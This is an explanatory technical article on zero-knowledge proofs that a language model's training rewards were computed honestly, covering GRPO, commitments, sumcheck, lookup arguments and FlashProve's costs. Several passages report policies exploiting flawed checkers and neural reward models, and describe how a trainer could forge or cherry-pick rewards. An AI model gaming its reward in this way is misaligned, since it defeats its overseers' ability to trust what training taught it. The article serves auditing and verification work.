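# Cryptographic proofs of the rewards used to train language models

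## What is a reward, and what would a proof of one say?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring what it does. Developers apply it to a large language model after the model has learned to predict text. The model writes answers to a collection of prompts, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make answers with high rewards more likely. Whoever sets the rewards therefore largely determines what the model learns at this stage.

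People outside the company that runs the training usually have to trust the company's account of what the rewards were. A cryptographic proof of a reward would be a short file that lets them check that a given number came from applying a given scoring procedure to a given answer. They would not need to repeat the scoring, and the company could keep the answer and the procedure secret.

### The training loop

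Researchers call the model under training the policy and each answer it produces a rollout. Training repeats a loop in which the trainer draws a prompt, the policy writes several rollouts for it, each rollout receives a reward, and the optimiser changes the policy's weights. *DeepSeek-R1*, a paper by the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI (2025), documents such a run in detail. At each training step, the policy wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and the 512 resulting rewards determined the update. Over 10,400 steps, the policy's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

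DeepSeek's update rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, rollout $i$ gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Training makes an answer more likely if its weight is positive and less likely if the weight is negative, and the same weight applies to every word fragment of the answer.

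Suppose the policy writes four answers and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared deviations average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. The right answer gets a weight of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) derives the general rule for rewards of 0 and 1. If a share $p$ of the group is right, right answers get a weight of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and wrong answers get $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$.

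Moving the 1 from the first answer to the second gives the wrong second answer a weight of +1.73 and the right first answer a weight of −0.58, so the update teaches the policy to prefer the wrong answer to the right one. The group's mean and spread stay the same, so a chart of average reward would show nothing odd. Other alterations can also change the weights of answers whose rewards were not altered. Raising the second answer's reward to 1 while leaving the first alone gives weights of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so all four change. Lowering the only 1 to 0 makes every reward equal to the mean, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

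Even an innocent difference in software can change the weights. The worked example in Yamani's online course lesson, *Advanced Understanding of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in DeepSeekMath*, divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when computing the standard deviation. With that convention, the weights in the four-answer case are 1.5 and −0.5. Their signs stay the same but their sizes change, so anyone who wants to prove the weights as well as the rewards has to fix the convention in advance.

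One bad reward in a group damages that group but may not damage the finished model. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) corrupted rewards at random while training an 8-billion-parameter model to write code. At noise rates up to 20%, the average result stayed within one percentage point of the clean run. Errors that follow a pattern can do far more harm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment on arithmetic tasks in which the scoring program wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The policy learned to exploit this, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, against 85.6% in the clean run. When a false acceptance occurred only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. Accidental, scattered errors may therefore have little effect on the finished model, but someone who tampers with rewards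 on purpose can choose the pattern. If proofs of rewards are worth their cost, it is because they protect against that kind of tampering.

### Rewards from networks and rewards from programs

A reward can come from a neural network or from an ordinary program, and the difference matters a great deal for proving it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a prompt that asks for an explanation of opportunity cost. The prompt has no definitive answer, so scoring a rollout means judging its clarity, accuracy and helpfulness. Developers do this with a reward model, a network that reads the prompt and the rollout and returns a score. DeepSeek's reward model for helpfulness had the same architecture as the policy, plus an output layer that produced a single number. DeepSeek trained it on 66,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as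 preferred.

Lambert's other prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20. Here a few lines of code suffice: find the number that the policy put in a box at the end of its answer, compare it with 77, and return 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For a programming task the code runs the policy's program against unit tests, for instance whether a Fibonacci function returns 55 when given 10. A program of this sort is a checker. (Machine-learning papers often call it a verifier, a word that cryptographers use for something else.)

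Many rewards combine a language model's judgments with a program's arithmetic. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical, legal and financial questions with rubrics, which are lists of criteria with positive or negative points attached. A language model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points and divides by the total of the positive ones. An answer that meets a criterion worth 5, misses one worth 3 and commits a fault worth −2 scores 3/8. A generative judge is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, so its score depends on every word of that reasoning.

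In the last stage of training, DeepSeek also combined sources, adding together program-checked correctness, a reward model's score and the proportion of words in the right language. It used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks, because it had seen policies learn to exploit them in large runs. A proof of the total reward in such a pipeline has to cover the reward model, the program and the addition.

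### What a cryptographic proof consists of

A prover makes such a proof, and a verifier checks it. For rewards, the prover is the trainer and the verifier is an auditor, meaning anyone who checks the trainer's claims without trusting the trainer. Both know a public statement, and the prover also knows some private values, called the witness. A relation specifies which witnesses fit which statements, and the prover must convince the verifier that it has a witness that fits the public statement.

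The public statement refers to private data through commitments. A commitment is a short digest of some data $m$, computed with a random value $s$ and written $\mathrm{Com}(m; s)$. After publishing it, the trainer cannot change the data, and nobody can recover the data from the digest. Without the random value, anyone could discover that a reference answer was 77 by hashing the numbers from 1 to 10,000 and checking which hash matched the published one.

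*ZKBoost* (2026), a paper on proving how a decision-tree model was trained, defines three properties that carry over directly to rewards. Completeness means that an honest prover can always produce a valid proof. Soundness means that a dishonest prover cannot prove a false statement, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing about the witness beyond the truth of the statement. The definition uses a strong form of soundness, under which a successful prover must know a witness. Proving only that a witness exists would establish little about committed data, because a digest is far shorter than the data behind it, and so for almost any digest there are other data with the same digest. The commitment is secure because nobody can find them.

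The proofs are also short and quick to check. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system that proves properties of a trained language model to an auditor, neither proof size nor checking time grows with the number of training steps. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that checking takes milliseconds to seconds across current systems. It also reports that proving is several orders of magnitude slower than the computation itself, and nearly every practical question about reward proofs depends on that slowdown.

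Part of the expense comes from the arithmetic. Proof systems compute in a finite field, for example the integers modulo a prime number, where every sum wraps around and every division by a nonzero number comes out exact. The prime-number question makes a small example. Let $a$ be the policy's answer, and let $e = a - 77$. The checker's comparison becomes two equations,

$$r \cdot e = 0, \qquad r = 1 - e \cdot t,$$

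where $t$ is an extra value that the prover supplies. If the answer is 77, then $e = 0$ and the second equation forces $r = 1$. If the answer is 80, then $e = 3$ and the first equation forces $r = 0$. The prover can satisfy the second by choosing $t$ as the inverse of 3, which modulo 101 is 34, since 3 × 34 = 102. (Real systems use far larger primes.) No choice of $t$ lets a trainer claim a reward of 1 for the answer 80.

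A real scoring procedure turns into millions or billions of such equations. The prover encodes its values as polynomials, and the verifier tests these at random points instead of checking the equations one at a time. This works because two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points of the field. With a degree of 1,000 and a field of $2^{64}$ elements, a false claim passes one random test with a probability below one in $10^{16}$.

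That reasoning needs exact arithmetic, but neural networks use floating-point numbers. These are rounded after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Most systems that prove a network's score first replace the network's numbers with integers, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the graphics processors ran. A checker that compares whole numbers or strings does not have this problem.

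### The reward relation

With these pieces the thing to be proved fits on a line. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ the rollout, $f$ the reward function and $h$ any hidden data that the function uses, such as a reference answer or a set of secret tests. The public statement consists of the reward $r$ and four commitments $c_x, c_y, c_f, c_h$. The relation holds if the prover knows data that match all four commitments and

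$$r = f(x, y, h).$$

For a reward model, $f$ is the network with its weights, and $h$ is empty. For a checker, $f$ is the program, and $h$ holds the tests or the answer key. For a rubric, $h$ holds the criteria and their points. If a generative judge picks its words at random, $h$ must also include the random seed, or the trainer could run the judge repeatedly and keep the verdict it liked.

Each commitment prevents a form of cheating. Without $c_f$, a trainer could pick a function that returns the desired number for any input, and without $c_y$, it could score a good answer and train on a bad one. In the four-answer group, attaching two valid proofs to the wrong rollouts would reverse what the policy learns, just as forged rewards would, so whoever checks the update must confirm that it uses the same $c_y$ as the proof. The timing of the commitments matters as much, but the relation above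 doesn't constrain it. A trainer that commits to the answer key after reading the rollout can enter 80 as the reference answer and prove, truthfully, that 80 matches it. The commitments to $f$ and $h$ must therefore be public before the policy writes its answers.

The relation also limits what $f$ can be. Some rewards depend on a human rating or a web search, which no equation can reproduce. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that zero-knowledge proofs cannot cover all computations of this kind in a standard cryptographic model, even if both sides may run for much longer than the computation took. It also shows that every such computation becomes provable if the outside source signs each of its answers cryptographically. Rewards could therefore still use human ratings, provided that the raters sign their scores. The proof would show that the trainer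 used the signed scores, but not that the raters were careful.

### Who would want one, and how much secrecy they need

The most ambitious use of a reward proof is an audit under a law or treaty. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act sets a threshold of about $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations for its strictest class of general-purpose models, and that regulators depend on companies to report the figure. For treaties, the paper cites nuclear and chemical weapons inspections as precedents, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 with no verification regime, as a warning. The EU threshold counts computation, however, so a duty to prove rewards would be a new kind of obligation.

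Decentralised training is a more immediate case, because strangers' computers do part of the work. A participant could return made-up rewards and collect credit for scoring it never did. Lambert lists INTELLECT-2, from May 2025, as the first publicly documented reinforcement-learning run distributed globally.

A buyer of scoring services may also want a proof. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical marketplace in which workers submit model-written responses, a provider scores them with its reward model, and a third company pays the workers according to the scores. If a worker disputes a payment, the score alone is no evidence that the provider used the promised model, or even that the score belongs to that worker's response. The provider could save money by using a cheaper model than the one it promised. In the rubric study by Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues,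 grading 1,000 medical tasks cost $133.20 with the most expensive reference judge and $0.45 with a small open model, under somewhat different settings. Policies trained with that small model came on average within one point of the study's best result. So a buyer who paid for an expensive judge and got a cheap one might lose little besides money, and might never notice the substitution from the trained model.

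These users do not all need zero knowledge. Integrity means that the reward is $f(x, y, h)$, and secrecy means that the auditor learns nothing else. An auditor who may see the prompts, the weights and the tests needs only integrity. That auditor can rerun the scoring or, if rerunning takes too much compute, check a short proof that need not hide anything. INTELLECT-2 is such a case, since Lambert's table lists its weights and data as open. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that many schemes for verifiable machine learning are not zero-knowledge, because they let both sides see the inputs and the model.

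A commercial laboratory facing a foreign inspector does need secrecy, as does anyone whose hidden tests would lose their value if published. But according to the same framework, proofs of training generally reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, because the public checking algorithm encodes it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues try to avoid this with a single public proof-checking program that reads a private description of the procedure. Proposals for treaty verification also include weaker forms of secrecy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes AI systems that would examine sensitive data and release only a harmless result. It lists this under "zero-knowledge work", but the assurance comes from trusting the AI system, not from a mathematical guarantee.

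### A proposal for committing to rewards

A short passage in the paper by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues gives the most specific published plan for including reward proofs in an audit of a whole training run. The paper's main design concerns pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Before the run starts, the trainer publishes a single digest covering the specification of the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. The auditor later picks training steps at random, and the trainer uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a system for proving that a program ran correctly, to prove that those steps followed the specification.

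Reinforcement learning breaks an assumption of this design because the policy generates its own training data. The paper lists this as number 11 of 13 open problems and names five additions it would require. The trainer would commit to the random seeds behind the rollouts, prove that the committed policy and seeds yield the stored rollouts, and commit to the reference model that keeps the policy from drifting. It would also prove that the update rule capped large changes where it should. The fifth addition covers the reward. A rule-based reward, such as whether code passes its tests, goes into the committed specification. A trained reward model has its own training run, so it gets a separate commitment, which the policy's specification references.

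As a first target they recommend rule-based training on mathematics and code in the style of DeepSeek-R1, because it removes the chain of reward-model commitments. That chain is a burden because DeepSeek produced the preference pairs for its helpfulness model by asking an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge pairs of answers. A full account of that one reward model would therefore lead back to V3 and to whatever shaped V3's judgements. But the recommended target covers only part of what DeepSeek did. The experimental model R1-Zero learned from rule-based rewards alone and would fit the target. The released R1 used preference-based rewards in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage.

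All this is a proposal. The authors have not built the reinforcement-learning extension, and they calculated their cost estimates for pre-training rather than measuring them. The recommendation also treats mathematics and code as one easy case because both rewards are deterministic functions. The reward for the prime-number question is plainly deterministic, and the comparison takes two equations. For code, $f$ includes a program that the policy has just written, an interpreter or compiler, and the operating system, so the reward is deterministic only if all of that software behaves identically on every run.

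## How can a neural network's score be proved?

A reward model may have billions of weights, but it performs only a few kinds of operation. Almost all of its computation is matrix multiplication. Between the multiplications, it rescales vectors and applies simple functions to individual numbers. Before proving a score $r = f(x, y)$, the trainer has to convert the network to integers and publish a commitment to them. The trainer then proves each operation with a suitable method and also proves that each operation took its input from the one before.

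### Integers and a commitment

Say the trainer picks a scale of 256 and stores every number as the nearest multiple of 1/256. Then 0.3 becomes 77 and 0.7 becomes 179. Their product, 13,783, is on a scale of 256², so the network has to divide it by 256 and drop the fraction before it carries on. A finite field has no rounding. The prover therefore supplies a quotient and a remainder, and the proof covers

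$$13783 = 256 \cdot 53 + 215, \qquad 0 \le 215 < 256.$$

The result, 53/256, is about 0.207, a little below the true 0.21. The range condition on the remainder is essential because without it a prover could claim a quotient of 10 and make up the difference with a remainder of 11,223.

Square roots work in a similar way. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes an integer version of the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3, whose layers divide each vector by the root of its mean square. The prover supplies the root, and the proof only checks it. For the vector (3, 4, 5, 6), the squares add up to 86, and dividing by the number of entries, 4, gives 21 with remainder 2. Wang's rule adds 1 to the 21 for numerical stability, giving 22. The root 4 passes because 4² ≤ 22 < 5², and no other positive integer would pass.

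Some researchers avoid the conversion to integers by checking floating-point results directly, within a tolerance.

The commitment to the weights must let the prover use them later without revealing them. Wang's proofs recompute a hash of each piece of a weight matrix and compare it with the published one. Many other systems use a polynomial commitment. The trainer encodes each matrix as a polynomial, publishes a digest of it, and can later prove the polynomial's value at any point a verifier chooses without revealing anything else about it. The verifier needs only the value at one random point.

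### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices in the ordinary way takes $n^3$ multiplications of single numbers. Checking a claimed product $C = AB$ takes far fewer. The verifier draws a random vector $r$ and tests whether

$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

Each of the three steps multiplies a matrix by a vector, which takes $n^2$ multiplications. For $n = 4096$, the total is about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. Computer scientists call this method Freivalds' check.

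Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C = \begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix},\quad r = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $Br = (17, 23)$ and $A(Br) = (17 + 46,\ 51 + 92) = (63, 143)$. Multiplying $C$ by $r$ also gives $(19 + 44,\ 43 + 100) = (63, 143)$, so the check passes. If the prover changes the 22 in $C$ to 23, the first entry of $Cr$ becomes $19 + 46 = 65$ instead of 63, and the check fails.

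The prover must not know $r$ in advance. A prover who knew that $r$ would be (1, 2) could replace the top row of $C$ with (21, 21), since 21 + 42 is also 63. The same forgery fails with $r = (1, 3)$, because the true row gives 85 and the forged row gives 84. In general, take a row where the false product differs from the true one, and let $d$ be the vector of differences in that row. The forgery passes the check only if $d \cdot r = 0$. At least one entry of $d$ is nonzero, and once the other entries of $r$ are fixed, exactly one value of the matching entry of $r$ makes the sum zero. In a field of $p$ elements, a random entry has a $1/p$ chance of being that value.

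Wang's framework reduces the comparison to a single number by weighting the entries with powers of a random $z$ and adding them up. With $z = 2$, the four entries of $C$ give $19 + 2 \cdot 22 + 4 \cdot 43 + 8 \cdot 50 = 635$. The same number can be computed from $A$ and $B$ without multiplying them together. The columns of $A$ condense to $1 + 4 \cdot 3 = 13$ and $2 + 4 \cdot 4 = 18$, the rows of $B$ condense to $5 + 2 \cdot 6 = 17$ and $7 + 2 \cdot 8 = 23$, and $13 \cdot 17 + 18 \cdot 23 = 635$. For an $a \times n$ matrix times an $n \times b$ matrix, the number of equations to prove falls from the order of $anb$ to the order of $an + nb$. If 1,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) pass through a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the number falls from about 17 billion to about 21 million.

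### The sumcheck protocol

These checks still require reading every entry of both matrices. FlashProve and many other inference provers use the sumcheck protocol, which reduces what the verifier must check to a few numbers per matrix product.

It starts by turning each matrix into a polynomial. Suppose a matrix has $2^\ell$ rows and columns, and label each row and column by $\ell$ bits. There is exactly one polynomial that equals the matrix entries when its variables are bits and in which no variable has a power above 1. For the matrices above, with one bit for the row and one for the column, these polynomials are

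$$\tilde A(x, k) = 1 + 2x + k, \quad \tilde B(k, y) = 5 + 2k + y, \quad \tilde C(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy.$$

Setting $x = y = 1$ in the last one gives 50, the bottom-right entry of $C$. The polynomials also have values at points that are not bits, and the protocol makes use of those. For any points $u$ and $v$,

$$\tilde C(u, v) = \sum_{k \in \{0,1\}^\ell} \tilde A(u, k)\, \tilde B(k, v).$$

When every variable is 0 or 1, this equation is the definition of a matrix product. Both sides have degree at most 1 in each variable, so if they agree at all of those values, they agree everywhere.

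The verifier picks $u$ and $v$ at random, say 2 and 3. Then $\tilde C(2, 3) = 100$, and the right-hand side is $5 \cdot 8 + 6 \cdot 10 = 100$. In a real network this sum has thousands of terms, and the verifier wants to avoid computing them. So the prover sends the polynomial inside the sum with $k$ left open:

$$g(k) = (5 + k)(8 + 2k) = 40 + 18k + 2k^2.$$

The verifier confirms that $g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100$, then picks a random value for $k$, say 4, and computes $g(4) = 144$. If the prover was honest, that value must equal $\tilde A(2, 4) \cdot \tilde B(4, 3) = 9 \cdot 16 = 144$. The verifier can check this with only one value from each matrix, without computing the sum.

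Suppose the prover again claims 23 instead of 22. The polynomial for the false $C$ equals 97 at (2, 3), so the prover needs a $g$ whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 97, such as $40 + 15k + 2k^2$. At $k = 4$ this $g$ gives 132, but the two matrices still give 144, so the verifier rejects. Any false $g$ agrees with the true one at no more than two points, because they are different quadratics.

Larger matrices need one round for each bit of $k$, so a 4,096 × 4,096 product takes 12 rounds. In each round, the prover sends a quadratic in the current bit, the verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the previous claim, and a fresh random number replaces the bit. The verifier fails to catch a false claim in a given round with probability at most $2/p$. A false $\tilde C$ could also have the right value at $(u, v)$ at the start, with probability at most $2\ell/p$. The total probability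 of accepting a false claim is therefore at most $4\ell/p$, or $48/p$ here, which is about $10^{-37}$ for a field of $2^{128}$ elements.

In practice, no verifier is present to choose the random values, so the prover derives them by hashing everything it has sent so far, a technique called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. The prover must therefore settle on $C$ before it learns $u$ and $v$. A dishonest prover can still try one false $C$ after another in private until the hash produces values that let one pass, which is why the chance of success has to be so small. At one in $10^{37}$ per attempt, the search is hopeless. Zero-knowledge versions of the protocol also add random masks to the polynomials to keep the data secret, because each $g$ reveals a little information about the matrices.

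### Functions that need a table

Matrix products consist of additions and multiplications, which suit finite-field arithmetic. The prover uses a lookup argument for the operations that don't suit it, namely the exponential in a model's attention layers and the activation functions between its matrices. The prover writes out a table of every permitted input with its output, then proves that each input-output pair in the computation appears in the table.

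Consider the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, on the integers from −2 to 2. The table has the rows (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Suppose a layer used the pairs (1, 1), (−2, 0) and (1, 1). In one common version of the argument, the prover first commits to the pairs and to the number of times each row occurs, here 1, 0, 0, 2 and 0. A random $\alpha$ then merges each pair $(a, b)$ into one number $a + \alpha b$. Writing $w_i$ for the merged pairs in the computation, $t_j$ for the merged table rows and $m_j$ for the counts, the prover shows that at a random point $\beta$

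$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\beta - w_i} = \sum_j \frac{m_j}{\beta - t_j}.$$

If the trainer includes the false pair (−2, 2), the left side has a term that no row on the right can match, so the two sides differ at almost every $\beta$.

A table for 16-bit inputs has 65,536 rows, which is manageable, but one for 32-bit inputs would have over four billion. Provers therefore keep numbers small through quantisation or split them into pieces and look up each piece. The range condition on the remainder 215 is also checked with a lookup, in a table of the numbers from 0 to 255. Wang lists six lookup schemes from recent years, from Plookup to cq, so this part of the method is still changing quickly.

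### Joining the layers

To prove a score, the proofs for separate layers must be linked. Otherwise, the trainer could run the first layer on the real rollout and the second on values computed from a better one, and each layer's proof would still be correct. Wang's framework links them by condensing each layer's output and the next layer's input with the same random $z$ and requiring the results to match.

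In a system built on sumcheck, linking the proof of each step to the one before takes almost no extra work. The proof of each matrix product ends with a claim about one value of $\tilde A$ and one of $\tilde B$. If $B$ holds weights, the prover settles the claim about $\tilde B$ by opening the commitment to the weights. $A$ is the output of the previous step, so the prover proves the claim about $\tilde A$ next. In attention layers, where the model compares tokens with one another, both matrices are computed from the text, so both claims go back a step. The proof therefore runs backward from the score to the tokens of the prompt and the rollout, where the remaining claims are checked against the commitments $c_x$ and $c_y$.

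The proof can be one file or many. Wang's framework cuts large matrices into short segments, proves each separately and merges the proofs in pairs until a single proof of constant size remains.

### Why one score is easier to prove than a reply

Reward models that return a single number are the easiest language models to prove computations for. The text already exists, so the network processes the prompt and the rollout in one pass, then multiplies one vector by one column of weights. A model that writes text has to multiply that vector by a matrix with a column for every token in its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000, proving that it chose the highest-scoring token takes 99,999 comparisons for each token it writes.

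A prover can also check a finished reply in a single pass, by feeding the prompt and reply through the network together and checking each token against the ones before it. The greater advantage of a scalar score is that it involves no choices between tokens. If the integer network differs slightly from the original, a score may change in its third decimal place. In a written reply, the same difference can change which token is chosen, and everything after that token may differ.

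Small errors in a score can still do harm, though. GRPO divides by the spread of the group, so a group of two answers gets weights of +1 and −1 however close the scores are. If the original network scores the answers 1.204 and 1.201, and the integer network scores them 1.202 and 1.203, the weights are swapped. The trainer can avoid this by scoring with the integer network during training, so that the proved score is the one the update used.

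### From small networks to FlashProve

Inference proofs, which show that a network produced a given output, have quickly become faster to generate. In January 2023, *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues) compared six proof systems on multi-layer perceptrons, which are among the simplest neural networks. The following year, a system called zkLLM took around 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model with 13 billion parameters. In 2025, another system, zkGPT, took less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a model about a hundred times smaller. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, the gap between proving and running a model has historically been many orders of magnitude, and much of the narrowing has happened in the last two years.

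The largest published step came on 2 November 2026, when Anthropic released FlashProve as open-source code. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a company to commit to a model and then prove that each reply came from that model. A customer could then detect whether a routing service had substituted a cheaper model or an attacker had altered the output. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion parameters.

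Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of the weights. According to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), an account of the technical report by the Chinese outlet 智东西, each expert layer sends a token to one of 128 specialised blocks and to one shared block, so about 17 billion parameters are active. FlashProve proves only the active part and that the router chose the right block. The proof hides the choice of block, the weights and the intermediate values, but not the model's architecture.

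The provider first spends about 39 minutes computing a commitment to the weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this commitment then covers roughly 16 million requests. For each request, the prover repeats the computation in integers, records every product, rounding and lookup, and proves that the record is correct. It keeps the weights, about 232 GB, in ordinary memory and loads them onto the graphics processor in segments, so a single 80 GB card is enough. Each inference requires about 2,000 sumchecks, according to *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026). The proof's security depends on the hash function BLAKE2 rather than on elliptic curves, which a quantum computer could break.

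Press reports put the speed at 110 tokens per second on one H100, Nvidia's widely used data-centre processor. That figure counts every token in the window, including the prompt. 智东西 reports that the prover handled 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each in about 223 seconds, which works out to 110 tokens per second. Each proof in that test checked only one output token, the one straight after the prompt, so the rate for checked output was about one token every nine seconds. When the team ran another test that checked every token of the replies, the proving time did not measurably change, and the rate came to 39.1 checked reply tokens per second.

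The higher figure applies to a scalar reward, since a reward model only processes input tokens. If FlashProve could handle a reward model of Maverick's size at the same speed, proving the score of a 1,024-token prompt and rollout would take about 9.3 seconds of one H100's time. A smaller reward model should take less time.

Batching accounts for much of the speed. A single request takes about 58 seconds, or 17.6 tokens per second. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports 123 tokens per second for batches of 64, a batch size that the project's documentation describes as unreliable on 80 GB cards. A proof is 18.78 MB, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. Pogorelec reports 21 seconds on one thread.

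Proving still takes much more processor time than ordinary inference. The team compared it with vLLM, a standard program for running language models, on the first stage of inference, in which the model reads its input. Proving took about 72 times as much processor time, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. The gain over earlier provers is large but harder to measure. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, repeats Anthropic's comparison with the only previous proof of the same model, which took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, implying a speed-up of more than 5,000 times. But 智东西 notes that the earlier system, VerInf, ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine, and proved a somewhat different task, so part of the speed-up comes from the hardware. Proof size doesn't depend on the machine in this way, and VerInf's proof was 93.6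 GB, about 5,000 times larger than FlashProve's.

FlashProve has limits that matter for rewards. Its window is 1,024 tokens, including both prompt and reply, and many reasoning rollouts are longer than that. It proves which token the integer model ranked highest, but the provider's floating-point model may have ranked a different one highest. In an example from Anthropic, the floating-point model advised boiling something for 7 minutes and the integer model chose 8. The verifier also needs the text of the prompt and the reply, because FlashProve was designed for a customer who already has both. The reward relation hides them behind commitments, so a reward prover would also have to show that the hidden tokens match $c_x$ and $c_y$. This would require hashing about a thousand tokens inside the proof, which is little work compared with proving the computation of a 17-billion-parameter model.

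Another limit is delay. FlashProve produces its proofs after the reply has gone out, so a customer may read a malicious answer before the check fails. The delay matters little to a trainer, which can use a reward immediately and prove it days later, as long as it published the commitments in time.

The security guarantees are unusually well documented but incomplete. Anthropic's model Claude did much of the work, so the team stated and proved the protocol's properties in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Pogorelec describes two verifiers, a fast one in C++ and a slow reference version in Lean, which agreed on every test proof. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. The prover has no formal guarantee. An error there cannot make a sound verifier accept a false statement, but it could leak the weights. 智东西 reports that the machine-checked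 proof of zero knowledge covers only requests proved one at a time. A trainer who wants that guarantee is therefore limited to 17.6 tokens per second instead of 110.

FlashProve is one of several such systems. 智东西 mentions another that the Israeli company Attestable published in August 2026, with results for the 31-billion-parameter model Gemma 4, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* gives its window as 16,000 tokens. One research group has also built a prover specifically for reward models.

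### Judges that write before they score

A generative judge gives up most of the advantages of a scalar score. It writes a text $t_1, \dots, t_m$, often running to thousands of tokens, and a small program extracts the score from it. The statement becomes

$$t_j = D\big(M(x, y, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}),\ u_j\big) \ \text{ for } j = 1, \dots, m, \qquad r = \mathrm{parse}(t_1, \dots, t_m).$$

Here $M$ is the judge, which gives every possible next token a probability, $D$ is the rule for choosing a token, and $u_j$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The program that extracts the score from the judge's output needs a commitment too, because if a judge writes "7/10" in the middle of its reasoning and "4/10" at the end, the score depends on which one the program reads.

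The usual rule for choosing a token lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the token whose segment contains the draw $u_j$. If "pass" has a probability of 0.6 and "fail" has 0.4, a draw of 0.73 gives "fail". To prove this, the prover has to compute an exponential for every token in the vocabulary and show that the draw lies between the running totals just before and just after the chosen token's probability is added. FlashProve covers only the choice of the top-scoring token.

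The trainer must not control the random draws behind the judge's verdict. If a judge passes a certain bad answer one time in ten, 20 runs produce at least one pass with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%, and the trainer can give a valid proof of that run. Deriving the draws from a hash of the commitment to the rollout doesn't prevent this, because the commitment contains a random value that the trainer chooses, and each new value would give a new set of draws. It is safer to derive the draws from a seed that the trainer commits to before training, a random number that the auditor publishes afterwards, and the rollout's position in the run.

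Making the judge always pick its top-scoring token removes the random draws, but its output can still vary between runs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial interfaces give varying answers even at this setting, as do common open-source programs run on one's own hardware. The prover may therefore compute a different verdict from the one ordinary software gave. If the two agreed on 99.9% of tokens, independently at each position, they would agree on a whole 2,000-token verdict only about 14% of the time. The trainer could accept any token whose score is close to the top score, but over 2,000 positions that tolerance might be enough to steer the verdict. Running the integer judge during training is again the cleaner solution.

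Cost grows with the number of tokens. Take a prompt and rollout of 1,000 tokens together. A scalar reward model reads them once. A generative judge might also read 200 tokens of instructions and write 1,800 tokens of reasoning, which makes 3,000. A rubric with ten criteria might take ten separate calls, each reading the same 1,000 tokens and 200 tokens of instructions and writing 300. At FlashProve's 110 tokens per second, the proving times for one reward would be:

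| Scoring method | Tokens to prove | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 1,000 | 9 seconds |
| One generative judge | 3,000 | 27 seconds |
| Three generative judges, averaged | 9,000 | 82 seconds |
| Ten-criterion rubric, one judge | 15,000 | 136 seconds |
| Ten-criterion rubric, three judges | 45,000 | 409 seconds |

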